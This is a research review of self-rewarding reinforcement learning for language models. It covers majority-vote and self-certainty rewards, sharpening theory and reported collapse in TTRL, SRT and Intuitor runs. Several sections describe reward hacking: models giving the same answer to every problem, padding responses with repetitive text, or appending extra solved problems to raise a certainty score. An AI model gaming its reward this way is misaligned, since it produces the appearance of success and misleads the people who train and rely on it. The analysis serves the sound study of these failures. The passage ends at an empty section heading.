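The theory of majority-vote training describes how the probability of each answer to a prompt changes with each update. This change is usually called sharpening, which *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines as any process that shifts a model toward the responses it is more certain of. Sharpening helps if those responses also tend to be better.

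For a single prompt, He et al. proved under two assumptions that majority-vote training eventually makes the policy give its initial majority answer every time.

### The best policy for a fixed label

Suppose the trainer has already taken the vote, so $r(x,y)$ is 1 for responses with the majority answer and 0 for the rest. The trainer then wants the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

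where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. To find it, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With this definition, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

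Because the reward is 1 or 0, $e^{r/\beta}$ is $e^{1/\beta}$ for every response with the majority answer and 1 for every other response. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. If the majority answer had total probability $p$ before the update, its new probability $p^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A full update thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not the answer is correct.

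### Repeating the update

With $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 2.72. If the policy gives answer A with probability 0.40, answer B with probability 0.35 and various other answers the rest of the time, a large enough vote picks A. The trainer then moves the policy to the optimum, makes it the new reference and repeats the process with another vote.

| Full updates | A | B | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
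| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Three updates raise the probability of A from 0.40 to 0.93 and reduce that of B from 0.35 to 0.04, so accuracy rises if A is correct and falls if B is correct. The updates favor A because it starts five percentage points ahead. B becomes less likely only because A becomes more likely, and it stays 1.4 times as likely as all answers other than A and B combined.

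A $\beta$ of 1 is far larger than the values used in actual training. The default runs in He et al. have no KL penalty, and when they added one, they set $\beta$ to 0.005. With that value, the factor is $e^{200}$, so a single full update would put almost all the probability on A. Training takes longer because each gradient step makes only a small part of that update.

The formula also describes training without a penalty in a simplified model from *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026), where each answer has its own adjustable score. The natural policy gradient, a version of policy gradient, changes each score in proportion to the difference between that answer's reward and the average reward. A step of size $\eta$ then multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{\eta}$. Steps of size 1 would produce the table above.

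He and colleagues use the current policy as the reference for the KL penalty at each step, so A's probability can approach 1. A KL penalty normally measures distance from the starting model, and with that reference and $\beta = 1$, A's probability would stop at 0.64.

### The theorem and its assumptions

In the theorem, each iteration $k$ consists of sampling $N$ rollouts, finding their most common answer and making one update that rewards it. He and colleagues make two assumptions:

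1. The majority answer is the same at every iteration.
2. Each update raises the probability of that answer.

In this analysis, the majority answer's probability $p_k$ converges to 1. The policy converges to the reference model restricted to responses that end in the initial majority answer. Different derivations of that answer keep their relative probabilities, so the policy's reasoning can still vary when its final answer no longer does.

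The proof treats a real update as covering a fraction $\eta_k$ of the distance to the optimum. Write $\alpha = e^{1/\beta}$ and let $\epsilon_k = 1-p_k$ be the probability still on other answers. Then

$$\epsilon_{k+1} = \epsilon_k\left(1-\eta_k\,\frac{(\alpha-1)(1-\epsilon_k)}{\alpha-(\alpha-1)\epsilon_k}\right).$$

The bracket is between 0 and 1, so $\epsilon_k$ keeps falling. Once $\epsilon_k$ is small, the bracket is close to $1-\eta_k(1-1/\alpha)$. For full updates ($\eta_k = 1$), this equals $e^{-1/\beta}$, or 0.37 when $\beta = 1$. If each update covers only a tenth of the distance ($\eta_k = 0.1$), it is 0.94 for the same $\beta$, so $\epsilon_k$ falls by about 6 percent per step.

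The second assumption is slightly too weak as stated. A probability can rise at every step and still level off at 0.6 if the rises shrink quickly enough. The proof in the appendix rules this out by requiring $\eta_k$ to stay above some positive minimum. This requirement can fail even in simple cases, such as Ding's model of a problem with two possible answers and three rollouts. In that model, the average change in the log-odds is proportional to $p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which goes to zero as $p$ approaches 1. The policy still converges on its majority answer, but more slowly than the theorem's geometric rate.

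Whether the first assumption holds depends on how many rollouts vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the majority answer in a sample of rollouts from the policy's most probable answer. If the remaining 0.25 of probability in the example above is spread thinly over many answers and the trainer breaks ties at random, a vote of eight rollouts picks B about 44 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for a vote of 1,024. With small votes, chance in the first few steps can decide which answer takes over.

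Sampling more answers per vote makes the label more stable, but not always more accurate. With two possible answers, the most probable one is correct only if the policy is right more than half the time. If it is right 45 percent of the time, a larger vote picks the wrong answer more reliably.

Hwang and Hwang prove a version of the first assumption for a related reward, in which an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it. They also add an exploration term, which pulls the policy toward giving all $n$ possible answers equal probability. If the term's coefficient is below $1/n$, almost every starting policy concentrates on the answer that was most probable at the start. With ten possible answers and a coefficient of 0.05, their formula gives that answer a final probability of about 95 percent. Stronger exploration can keep the correct answer among the samples,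 but it can't move the correct answer ahead of a wrong one because it treats all answers alike.

He and colleagues tested both assumptions by training on four problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step for 50 steps. The majority answers started with 7 to 15 percent of the probability. That share rose at each of the first ten steps on all four problems, and by step 50 it was between 98.5 and 99.8 percent. The majority answer to each problem never changed. On one problem, the probability left on other answers fell by a third to a half every five steps from step 20 onward, which is close to geometric decay.

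This is good evidence for the theorem when a model trains on a single problem with a majority vote over a very large number of rollouts, but the default runs in the same paper use eight rollouts per problem and about 17,000 problems.

### Certainty rewards

He and colleagues extend the argument to rewards that increase with the probability of the response itself. For any two responses $y$ and $y'$, the best policy for a fixed reward satisfies

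$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y'\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r(x,y')}{\beta}\right).$$

If the more probable response also gets the higher reward, its lead grows with each update. He et al. give a proof sketch of this that excludes self-certainty, because an improbable response can score as highly on it as a probable one. They include token entropy, but the same objection seems to apply, since token entropy also depends on how peaked the distributions are and not on which tokens the policy drew from them.

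*PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact solution for the case where the reward is the logarithm of a response's probability under the starting model. The best policy raises every starting probability to the power $1+1/\beta$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities are squared before rescaling, so three responses with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 become 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. The second response gains slightly, whereas a majority vote would cut it to 0.21. The process stops there because the starting model doesn't change. If the reward and the reference both follow the current policy, each round squares the probabilities again, and the most probable response eventually gets nearly all the probability.

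Training for certainty and training for agreement can also sharpen a model toward different answers. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer by 35 different derivations, each with a probability of 0.01, and its most common wrong answer by a single derivation with a probability of 0.05. A majority vote over many samples will pick the correct answer, which has a total probability of 0.35. Repeatedly sharpening the distribution over individual responses will instead lead to the wrong answer, because its derivation is the most likely single response.

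### Two different endings

He and colleagues connect their theorem to collapse, writing that the same mechanism amplifies errors when the model's confidence is a poor guide to correctness. The theorem by itself implies a milder effect than collapse. This inference comes from comparing several papers, which He and colleagues don't do. Ding makes part of the same point, objecting that theories of a single problem can't explain why all problems would end up with the same answer.

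If the model's answers to every prompt converge on the first majority answer, accuracy settles at the starting model's maj@k, the share of prompts whose first majority answer was right. In Zuo and colleagues' AIME 2024 run, 37 percent of the pseudo-labels were right at the start, so accuracy would settle at 37 percent from this process alone.

Accuracy can fall somewhat during training. Suppose a training set has two prompts. On one, the correct answer leads with probability 0.60, and on the other, the correct answer is B from the table above. With full updates at $\beta = 1$, average accuracy rises from 0.475 to 0.505 and then 0.508, before falling back toward 0.5, because the correct majority answer gains probability quickly at first while B is still losing it. The fall can be much larger if correct answers are often close runners-up. Accuracy ends at the share of prompts whose initial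 majority answer was correct.

The reward has other optima, and some of them leave accuracy far lower. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, point out that a policy can earn the maximum reward by giving an identical response to every prompt. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, similarly warn that answering "0" to all mathematics problems would fool a majority vote. Take 100 prompts where the first majority is right on 60 and the correct answer is 1 on two:

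| Final policy | Average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer to each prompt | 1 | 1.00 |
| The first majority answer to each prompt | 1 | 0.60 |
| "1" to every prompt | 1 | 0.02 |

A KL penalty breaks this tie in principle, because the policies differ in how far they are from the starting model. Restricting a model to responses with an answer of initial probability $p$ gives a divergence of $-\log p$. That is 0.9 for a majority answer with probability 0.40, and 6.9 for an answer the model gave once in a thousand tries. Shafayat and colleagues usually multiply the divergence by 0.001, so the penalties differ by only 0.006 of a reward point, far too little to rule out giving the same answer to every question.

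That ending violates the theorem's first assumption, because the majority answer to a prompt changes, for example from 12 to 1. Updates on that prompt raise the probability of only the answer that is already ahead, so they can't cause this change unless a small vote picks a different answer by chance. Otherwise, the shift toward 1 must come from training on other prompts.

He and colleagues' own paper contains signs of such a push. Their single-problem tests can't show it because those runs had no other prompts, but they also measure how long various models last in majority-vote training. They count a model as collapsed once fewer than 1 percent of its rewards match the gold-label rewards. Once all rollouts for a prompt agree, each gets a reward of 1, so the share of matching rewards equals accuracy. If training only entrenched the first majority answers, that share would stay at the fraction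 of those answers that were right. For it to fall below 1 percent, either nearly every first majority was wrong or the majorities changed.

The theorem describes repeated updates on the same prompt, but a default run makes only one pass through about 17,000 problems, in about 270 steps of 64 problems each. One small base model had almost no matching rewards left by step 200, before the trainer had returned to any problem, so the theorem can't explain that collapse on its own.

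In another appendix test, He and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, fixed each prompt's label by a single majority vote, and made 1,024 updates on the same rollouts. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on three competition test sets fell to zero. They take this as confirmation that training can reach the optimum for a fixed label. The fall in accuracy is more puzzling, because with fixed labels, giving the same answer to every prompt earns a reward only on prompts whose label matches it. Updates on some prompts can therefore ruin the answers to others even when the reward no longer favours a common answer. Reusing old rollouts for so many updates probably contributed, since Shafayat and colleagues found that training was stable when they used labels from the starting model with fresh rollouts.

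### What a theory of one prompt leaves out

The theorem treats each prompt as though it had its own policy, but all prompts share the model's parameters. Ding's mathematical model adds this in the simplest possible way. Each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and $z_i$ is the log-odds of one of them on problem $i$. Part of $z_i$ belongs to that problem alone, and part comes from a shared parameter that shifts all problems in the same direction, with strength $\lambda$. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $F(z_i)$ is the push that problem $i$'s own vote produces, then on average

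$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems.

The first term is the sharpening that He and colleagues describe. It weakens as $N$ grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training, but the second term does not. The second term is zero if as many problems lean one way as the other, because their effects cancel, but random sampling soon creates a slight imbalance. The shared parameter then shifts every problem slightly in the same direction, which changes the votes on undecided problems and adds to the imbalance. With three rollouts per problem, this feedback occurs while answer probabilities are between about 0.21 and 0.79. Problems on which the model is more confident dampen it.

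Adding problems slows the first process and gives the second more time, so the outcome changes at a critical number of problems. In one set of Ding's simulations, where the initial majority answer was right on 80 percent of problems, this number was about 536. With the same algorithm and settings, runs with fewer problems kept each problem's own majority answer, and accuracy stayed near 0.80. When there were more problems, every problem ended with the same answer, and accuracy fell to 0.50 while the reward rose to 0.999.

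Ding also trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to judge which of two groups of digits has the larger sum. No run collapsed when the network's design cancelled any shift common to all inputs, but collapse returned when Ding added a shared shift back. The theory predicted much less well which ordinary networks would fail. In one group with almost no predicted risk, 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

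Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and names that as the most important next step.

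## Training runs that reward agreement between answers

In Ding's mathematical model, majority-vote training can end with the same answer to every problem. Several groups have seen this happen in pretrained language models, usually after the training had worked well for a while.

Zuo and colleagues published test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) in April 2025, and Shafayat and colleagues published almost the same method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), a month later. Both use the majority-vote reward, and they differ mainly in their data. TTRL trains a model on the questions it will later be tested on, without their answers, while SRT usually trains on one set of problems and tests on others.

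### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each test. They made 80 passes through the 30 problems of AIME 2024, 30 passes through a set of easier AMC competition problems, and 10 passes through MATH-500. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training, usually averaged over 16 responses per problem.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 |
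| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 |

The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. All six models improved on AMC and MATH-500, though the Llama and Mistral instruction models gained less than the Qwen models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the changes were small, from −1.4 to +4.9 points across six models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on the other tests after training on any one of them, so the training did more than fit the questions it used.

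Standard TTRL is still a common baseline. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that a modified version raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 from 29.1 to 55.8 percent, 9.1 points above standard TTRL's score.

After training, the models' single responses were also more accurate than their majority votes had been before training. He and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses per problem from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the majority answer was right 50.8 percent of the time. After TTRL, a single response was right 68.1 percent of the time. For the 1.5B model, the figures were 37.3 and 48.9 percent. The paper reports these as AIME 2024 results, but both trained scores are identical to the AMC scores in the table above, so the comparison probably concerns AMC.

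If training had only entrenched each problem's first majority answer, accuracy couldn't have exceeded that of the first vote. Some majorities must therefore have changed from wrong to right, presumably because training on other problems improved the shared parameters. He and colleagues conclude that TTRL lets a model solve a broader range of problems, but their comparison doesn't establish that, because the untrained model may already have produced the correct answer as its second or third most common one.

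It is less clear how close TTRL comes to training with gold labels. Zuo and colleagues report that it approaches the accuracy of a model trained on the same test questions with their answers. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, made the same comparison with Qwen2.5-7B and found large gaps:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 33.1 | 59.1 |
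| TTRL | 22.1 | 52.3 | 80.4 |
| Gold labels | 62.7 | 82.6 | 90.8 |

Part of the gap may arise because a model that trains repeatedly on 30 problems and their answers can memorise the answers. But the gap is also widest on the hardest test, where the majority answer is most often wrong.

Shafayat and colleagues avoided the memorisation problem by testing on problems outside the training set. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 rollouts per prompt. With training problems from MATH and from past AIME competitions, SRT performed nearly as well as training with gold labels. In the current version of their paper, which also covers synthetic reasoning tasks, they report that the model's votes improved along with its answers, so each round of training started from better labels than the last.

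### The rise and the fall

Training on DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, gave a different result. Accuracy on three held-out competition tests rose about as fast as with gold labels and peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps. Then it fell, while the self-generated reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. Shafayat and colleagues describe the collapse as sudden and complete.

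He and colleagues found the same sequence with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the same problems. Early on, training on majority votes worked as well as training on gold labels, and sometimes better, as measured on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Later the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on all three tests declined. The decline was gradual in this case, and the model didn't fully collapse during its single pass through the data.

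They also tracked *reward accuracy*, the share of majority-vote rewards that match what the gold label would have given. It fell too, but that alone is weak evidence of reward hacking. For example, in Zuo and colleagues' AIME run, it would have dropped from 92 to 37 percent if every group of rollouts had become unanimous without any majority answer changing. The falling scores on the held-out tests show that the model in He and colleagues' run was getting worse.

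The votes also become one-sided much faster than under gold labels. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 and measured the majority ratio, the share of a problem's rollouts that give the most common answer. With pseudo-labels, the ratio quickly reached its upper limit, and accuracy levelled off around step 125. They conclude that the model was learning to be consistent whether or not it was correct.

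Some of this difference would appear even in a healthy run. When all the rollouts on a hard problem are wrong, gold labels give each of them a reward of 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A vote always has a winner, so it keeps pushing the model toward a single answer on these problems. Once the rollouts agree, the model stops learning from them too. This explains a plateau like the one Yang and colleagues saw, but not a collapse.

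### The same answer to everything

Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs of their collapsed model and found nearly random strings of tokens followed by a stock sentence such as "the solution is 1", with the same answer for every problem. The reward depends only on whether final answers match, so the text before them doesn't affect it.

The text before the answer sometimes stays coherent. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems, using a vote among 16 responses to set each label. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. The paper includes two of its responses from step 846.

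One problem is to prepare a sucrose solution with a mole fraction of 0.0348 from 100 g of water. The response correctly calculates that this takes 0.2 moles of sucrose, or 68.4 g, but gives 0 as its final answer. The other problem is to find the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ and slowed by a frictional torque of $k$ times its speed. The response correctly derives $\tau_0/k$, but also gives 0 as its final answer. Both responses earned the full reward because all the other rollouts had answered 0 too.

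At step 846, the model could still solve at least these two problems. Its measured accuracy had fallen further than its ability because the evaluation, like the reward, scores only the final answer. Two examples aren't enough to show how common this was. Nor do they show whether coherent reasoning with a constant answer is a different outcome from the random text that Shafayat and colleagues found, or an earlier stage of the same one.

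Any constant answer would earn the full reward, so the reward alone doesn't explain why the answer was 0 or 1. One plausible explanation is that small whole numbers are fairly common answers to mathematics problems, so they would get some votes early on. None of these papers tests that explanation.

### Training settings and data

He and colleagues varied four settings one at a time to check whether a poor choice had caused the decline in Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

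| Setting | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch size (problems per parameter update) | 1 to 64 | Collapse within 20 steps at 1; most stable at 64 |
| Rollouts per problem | 4, 8, 16, 32 | Collapse within 180 steps at 32 and 220 at 16; stable for the whole pass at 4 and 8 |
| KL penalty | None or 0.005 | The penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps and made training more erratic |
| Sampling temperature | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | Unstable at 0.6 and 0.8; stable for longer at 1.2, but with a lower peak |

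Each step in these runs draws new rollouts for 64 problems. With a mini-batch size of 64, the trainer updates the model once per step. With a size of 1, it makes 64 updates per step, so most updates use responses from an older version of the policy. He and colleagues attribute the early collapse to these stale rewards. The number of updates may also matter, since 20 steps with a mini-batch size of 1 contain 1,280 updates rather than 20.

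More rollouts led to faster collapse, which is surprising because a larger vote identifies the model's most common answer more reliably. He and colleagues suggest that a larger group strengthens the majority signal, but in their formula, the factor that multiplies the odds of the majority answer doesn't depend on how many rollouts vote. Another possible reason is that larger groups are less often unanimous. If the model gives its most common answer 90 percent of the time, all the rollouts agree in 43 percent of groups of eight, but in only 3 percent of groups of 32. Unanimous groups don't push the model further towards that answer, so the larger groups continue to push it long after most of the smaller ones have stopped.

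He and colleagues then combined the most stable settings and trained for longer. The model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. This is good evidence that tuning these settings doesn't prevent collapse in this model on this data. The paper's abstract goes further and attributes the timing of collapse to the starting model "rather than engineering choices". That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own results, in which the same model collapsed anywhere from before step 20 to around step 1,000 depending on the settings.

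The training data also matter, but the evidence is mixed on which aspect of them is important. He and colleagues trained the same model separately on four sets of mathematics problems, for one pass each. Reward hacking was clear on the two largest sets, which had about 40,000 and 56,000 problems, but on the sets of 8,000 and 17,000, accuracy was still steady or rising when training ended. At 64 problems per step, however, one pass takes about 125 steps on the smallest set and 875 on the largest, so the models trained on larger sets may have failed only because they trained for longer.

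A separate test with equal numbers of steps does support the idea that the size of the training set matters, at least for very small sets. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs on 512 or more did not.

Shafayat and colleagues suspect that training on DAPO is prone to reward hacking because the problems are hard. They argue that on hard problems, a model can learn to give consistent answers more easily than correct ones. The difference between their MATH and DAPO results fits this explanation, as do their runs on easier subsets of DAPO, though MATH and DAPO differ in more than difficulty.

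### Model families and earlier training

How long a model can train under majority voting before it collapses also depends heavily on the model. He et al. compared 11 models from the Qwen and Llama families on DAPO. All the Llama models collapsed. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed first, by step 40. Versions with extra mathematical training collapsed next, then a version fine-tuned on example responses, and then the standard instruction-tuned model.

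Some models in the Qwen family didn't collapse during the run. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model fine-tuned on the reasoning of a stronger one, kept their majority-vote reward between about 0.3 and 0.6. More than 80 percent of the second model's rewards stayed correct throughout. The ordinary base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B both collapsed, reaching a reward of 1.0 by step 180. Instruction tuning was associated with the longest time without collapse among the Llama models, but it didn't prevent collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

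Rahman and colleagues found a similar split with a different set of problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved under majority voting in mathematics and science, but every other model they tried eventually failed. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, got worse at mathematics while its reward rose.

For each model separately, Rahman and colleagues kept only the problems that it solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, and drew equally from each level of difficulty. The models therefore began with similar accuracy on their own training problems, which makes it less convincing to explain the results by saying that weaker models start with more wrong majorities. Some models could still have had more wrong majorities than others, because a wrong answer is more likely to win the vote when a model keeps making the same mistake than when its mistakes are scattered.

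Rahman and colleagues propose instead that the models differ in what they call faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning supports the final answer. They had another language model judge this and found that Llama's correct math answers often came with reasoning that didn't support them.

To test the idea, the researchers varied how Llama-3.2-3B was trained before reinforcement learning. One version was first trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and another wasn't. They then fine-tuned each version on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final write-up of the solution.

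With the full traces, both versions then improved under majority voting, and the one trained on the mathematical text improved much more. Neither made substantial progress without the traces. The standard instruction-tuned Llama model stayed flat or got worse. Differences between model families therefore partly reflect what their developers trained them on.

This experiment shows that earlier training can change the outcome, but it doesn't show that faithfulness is the reason. The model also learned from the traces to write longer solutions and probably to solve more problems. The traces contained about a billion tokens, compared with 0.27 billion for the write-ups alone.

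There is little evidence on how model size affects collapse. In both pairs of models that He and colleagues compared, the larger one collapsed first. Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8B version of OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra mathematical training, collapsed about 40 steps before the 3B version. They suggest that larger models respond more strongly to wrong rewards. Zuo and colleagues argue that larger models should benefit more because their votes are more accurate. In their results, the average score after TTRL was 48.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 51.1 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. Both claims could be true, because a larger model could reach a higher peak and still collapse sooner.

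Training runs by different groups show that this failure occurs in several model families and on more than one kind of problem. He and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but their runs can't establish this, because the largest model they trained has 8 billion parameters and nearly all their problems are mathematical. The 1,000-step run used a single 1.7B model. Some models did not collapse during one pass through DAPO, but this doesn't show that collapse is avoidable, since Qwen3-1.7B-Base also got through one pass with suitable settings and failed later. There is also no accepted theory that would extend these results to other models. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, notes that the field lacks a formal framework for when majority-vote labels are reliable.

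### The model collapse step

He et al. measure the differences between models using the *model collapse step*, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent. They propose it as a quick way to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary RLVR, which helps a developer choose which base model to train.

The experiment covered seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. It measured the step at which each model collapsed under majority voting and, separately, how much its AIME 2024 score rose after one pass through DAPO with gold labels. Models that collapsed later generally gained more from the gold labels. The collapse step predicted these gains better than a common alternative, the difference between a model's pass@256 and its pass@1.

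To reduce the compute the test needed, He and colleagues used unstable settings, with a mini-batch size of 1. The seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps, and their ranking stayed roughly the same as under the default settings. They estimate that the seven tests took 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for running RLVR on every model.

Seven models is a small sample for this kind of claim, and they fall into two clusters. Three collapsed by step 22, and four lasted past step 100. A strong correlation could come mostly from the difference between the clusters. It would then be little help in choosing between two models that both last more than 100 steps, which is the choice a developer is more likely to face.

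He and colleagues also say that the method needs no gold labels, but applying their definition requires the correct answers to check that fewer than 1 percent of the rewards are correct. A developer without labels could watch for the majority-vote reward to approach 1, but this can also happen in a healthy run, as it did in He and colleagues' run on 32 problems, where the reward rose to nearly 1 while accuracy remained high. A better warning sign might be the same answer winning the vote on many unrelated problems, which the developer can count without labels.

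## Training runs that reward confidence

Certainty rewards don't require a vote, so trainers can also use them when the model writes programs. Performance usually improves early in training and falls later, as it does when the reward is agreement. Training on certainty tends to distort the length and wording of responses, whereas majority-vote training can lead the model to give the same answer to every question.

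### How a model can exploit each formula

A reward that multiplies the token probabilities favours short responses, because every extra token lowers the product. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the logarithm of this product, the model's accuracy and response length both dropped sharply.

Averaging the log-probabilities removes this bias, but a model can raise an average by adding easy tokens. Suppose an answer has ten tokens with a log-probability of −0.5 each, and the model then repeats a phrase for another 90 tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, so give those tokens −0.01 each:

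$$\frac{10 \times (-0.5) + 90 \times (-0.01)}{100} = -0.059.$$

The score has risen from −0.5 almost to the maximum of zero, but the answer is no better. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the averaged reward, its responses became too long and training destabilised. The model already repeated itself a lot before training, so the padding was not new behaviour.

Negative token entropy has the same weakness, because a model stuck in a loop assigns very high probability to its next token. After only a few updates on this reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced the same character for every prompt. Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so padding can raise it.

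He and colleagues compared five rewards on one model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the DAPO mathematics problems and tuning the settings separately for each reward. They found three patterns:

| Reward | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty; majority vote | Gradual decline, without collapse in one pass through the data |
| Product of token probabilities | Length collapse: the responses became too short |
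| Average log-probability; negative token entropy | Repetition collapse: repeated text filled the responses |

The last two patterns are expected from the arithmetic. He et al. suggest that normalising for length would probably reduce the bias towards brevity. In their comparison, however, the averaged log-probability, a length-normalised version of the product, led to repetition instead.

### Intuitor's gains

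The best-known case for certainty rewards is Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as the only reward. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems and compared the result with models trained on gold labels and on majority votes. The table gives accuracy in percent. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, and CRUXEval-O tests predicting a given program's output.

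| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Gold labels | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Models trained on self-certainty scored slightly lower in mathematics than models trained on gold labels, but much higher in programming, which none of the models had trained on. The lead on LiveCodeBench disappeared with larger models. Qwen2.5-7B scored 19.0 percent after training on self-certainty and 20.0 percent after training on gold labels, while the 14B model scored 30.0 and 29.6 percent.

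Some of these gains have little to do with reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2 to 71.1 percent on GSM8K, but before training it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. In one published LiveCodeBench example, the model trained on gold labels returned the blank template without writing a program, so part of the gap on that test may also come from following instructions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this for several certainty rewards in *No Free Lunch* and found that the early improvement came mainly from following instructions better, while reasoning improved only a little.

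He and colleagues took 25 problems from MATH-500 and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately, with averaged log-probability as the reward. They checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. That answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in what it had preferred at the start.

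### Self-certainty as an objective and as a weight

Using self-certainty directly as the training objective pushes a model to sharpen its token distributions everywhere. Intuitor uses it only to compare responses within a group, so a rise in confidence that they all share gives none of them an advantage.

Zhao and colleagues tried both direct optimisation and relative weighting. Direct optimisation raised accuracy at first but then made the model collapse. Training with relative weighting was stable and reached a higher accuracy, and they conclude that it mitigates reward hacking.

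It doesn't remove the incentive, though. In every group, the most self-certain rollouts still become more probable, and the next group is sampled from a policy that has already shifted towards them. The runs were also short (58 steps for the Qwen models up to 3B and 117 for the larger ones), so the ablation mostly shows that direct optimisation fails sooner.

Zhao and colleagues also compared using a frozen copy of the starting model and using the current policy to calculate self-certainty. When the frozen copy calculated it, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The extra text raised the average score, responses suddenly got longer, and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current policy calculated the score, and the researchers argue that a reward that changes with the policy prevents such exploitation.

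Their appendix weakens that argument. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at the start of training under the original settings, with the current policy doing the scoring. It solved the problem and then started an unrelated one, much like the policy that exploited the frozen copy. The model did this before training, but training made it worse. Zhao and colleagues stabilised the run with a simpler system prompt, a lower learning rate and more responses per problem.

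### Longer runs with the weighted form

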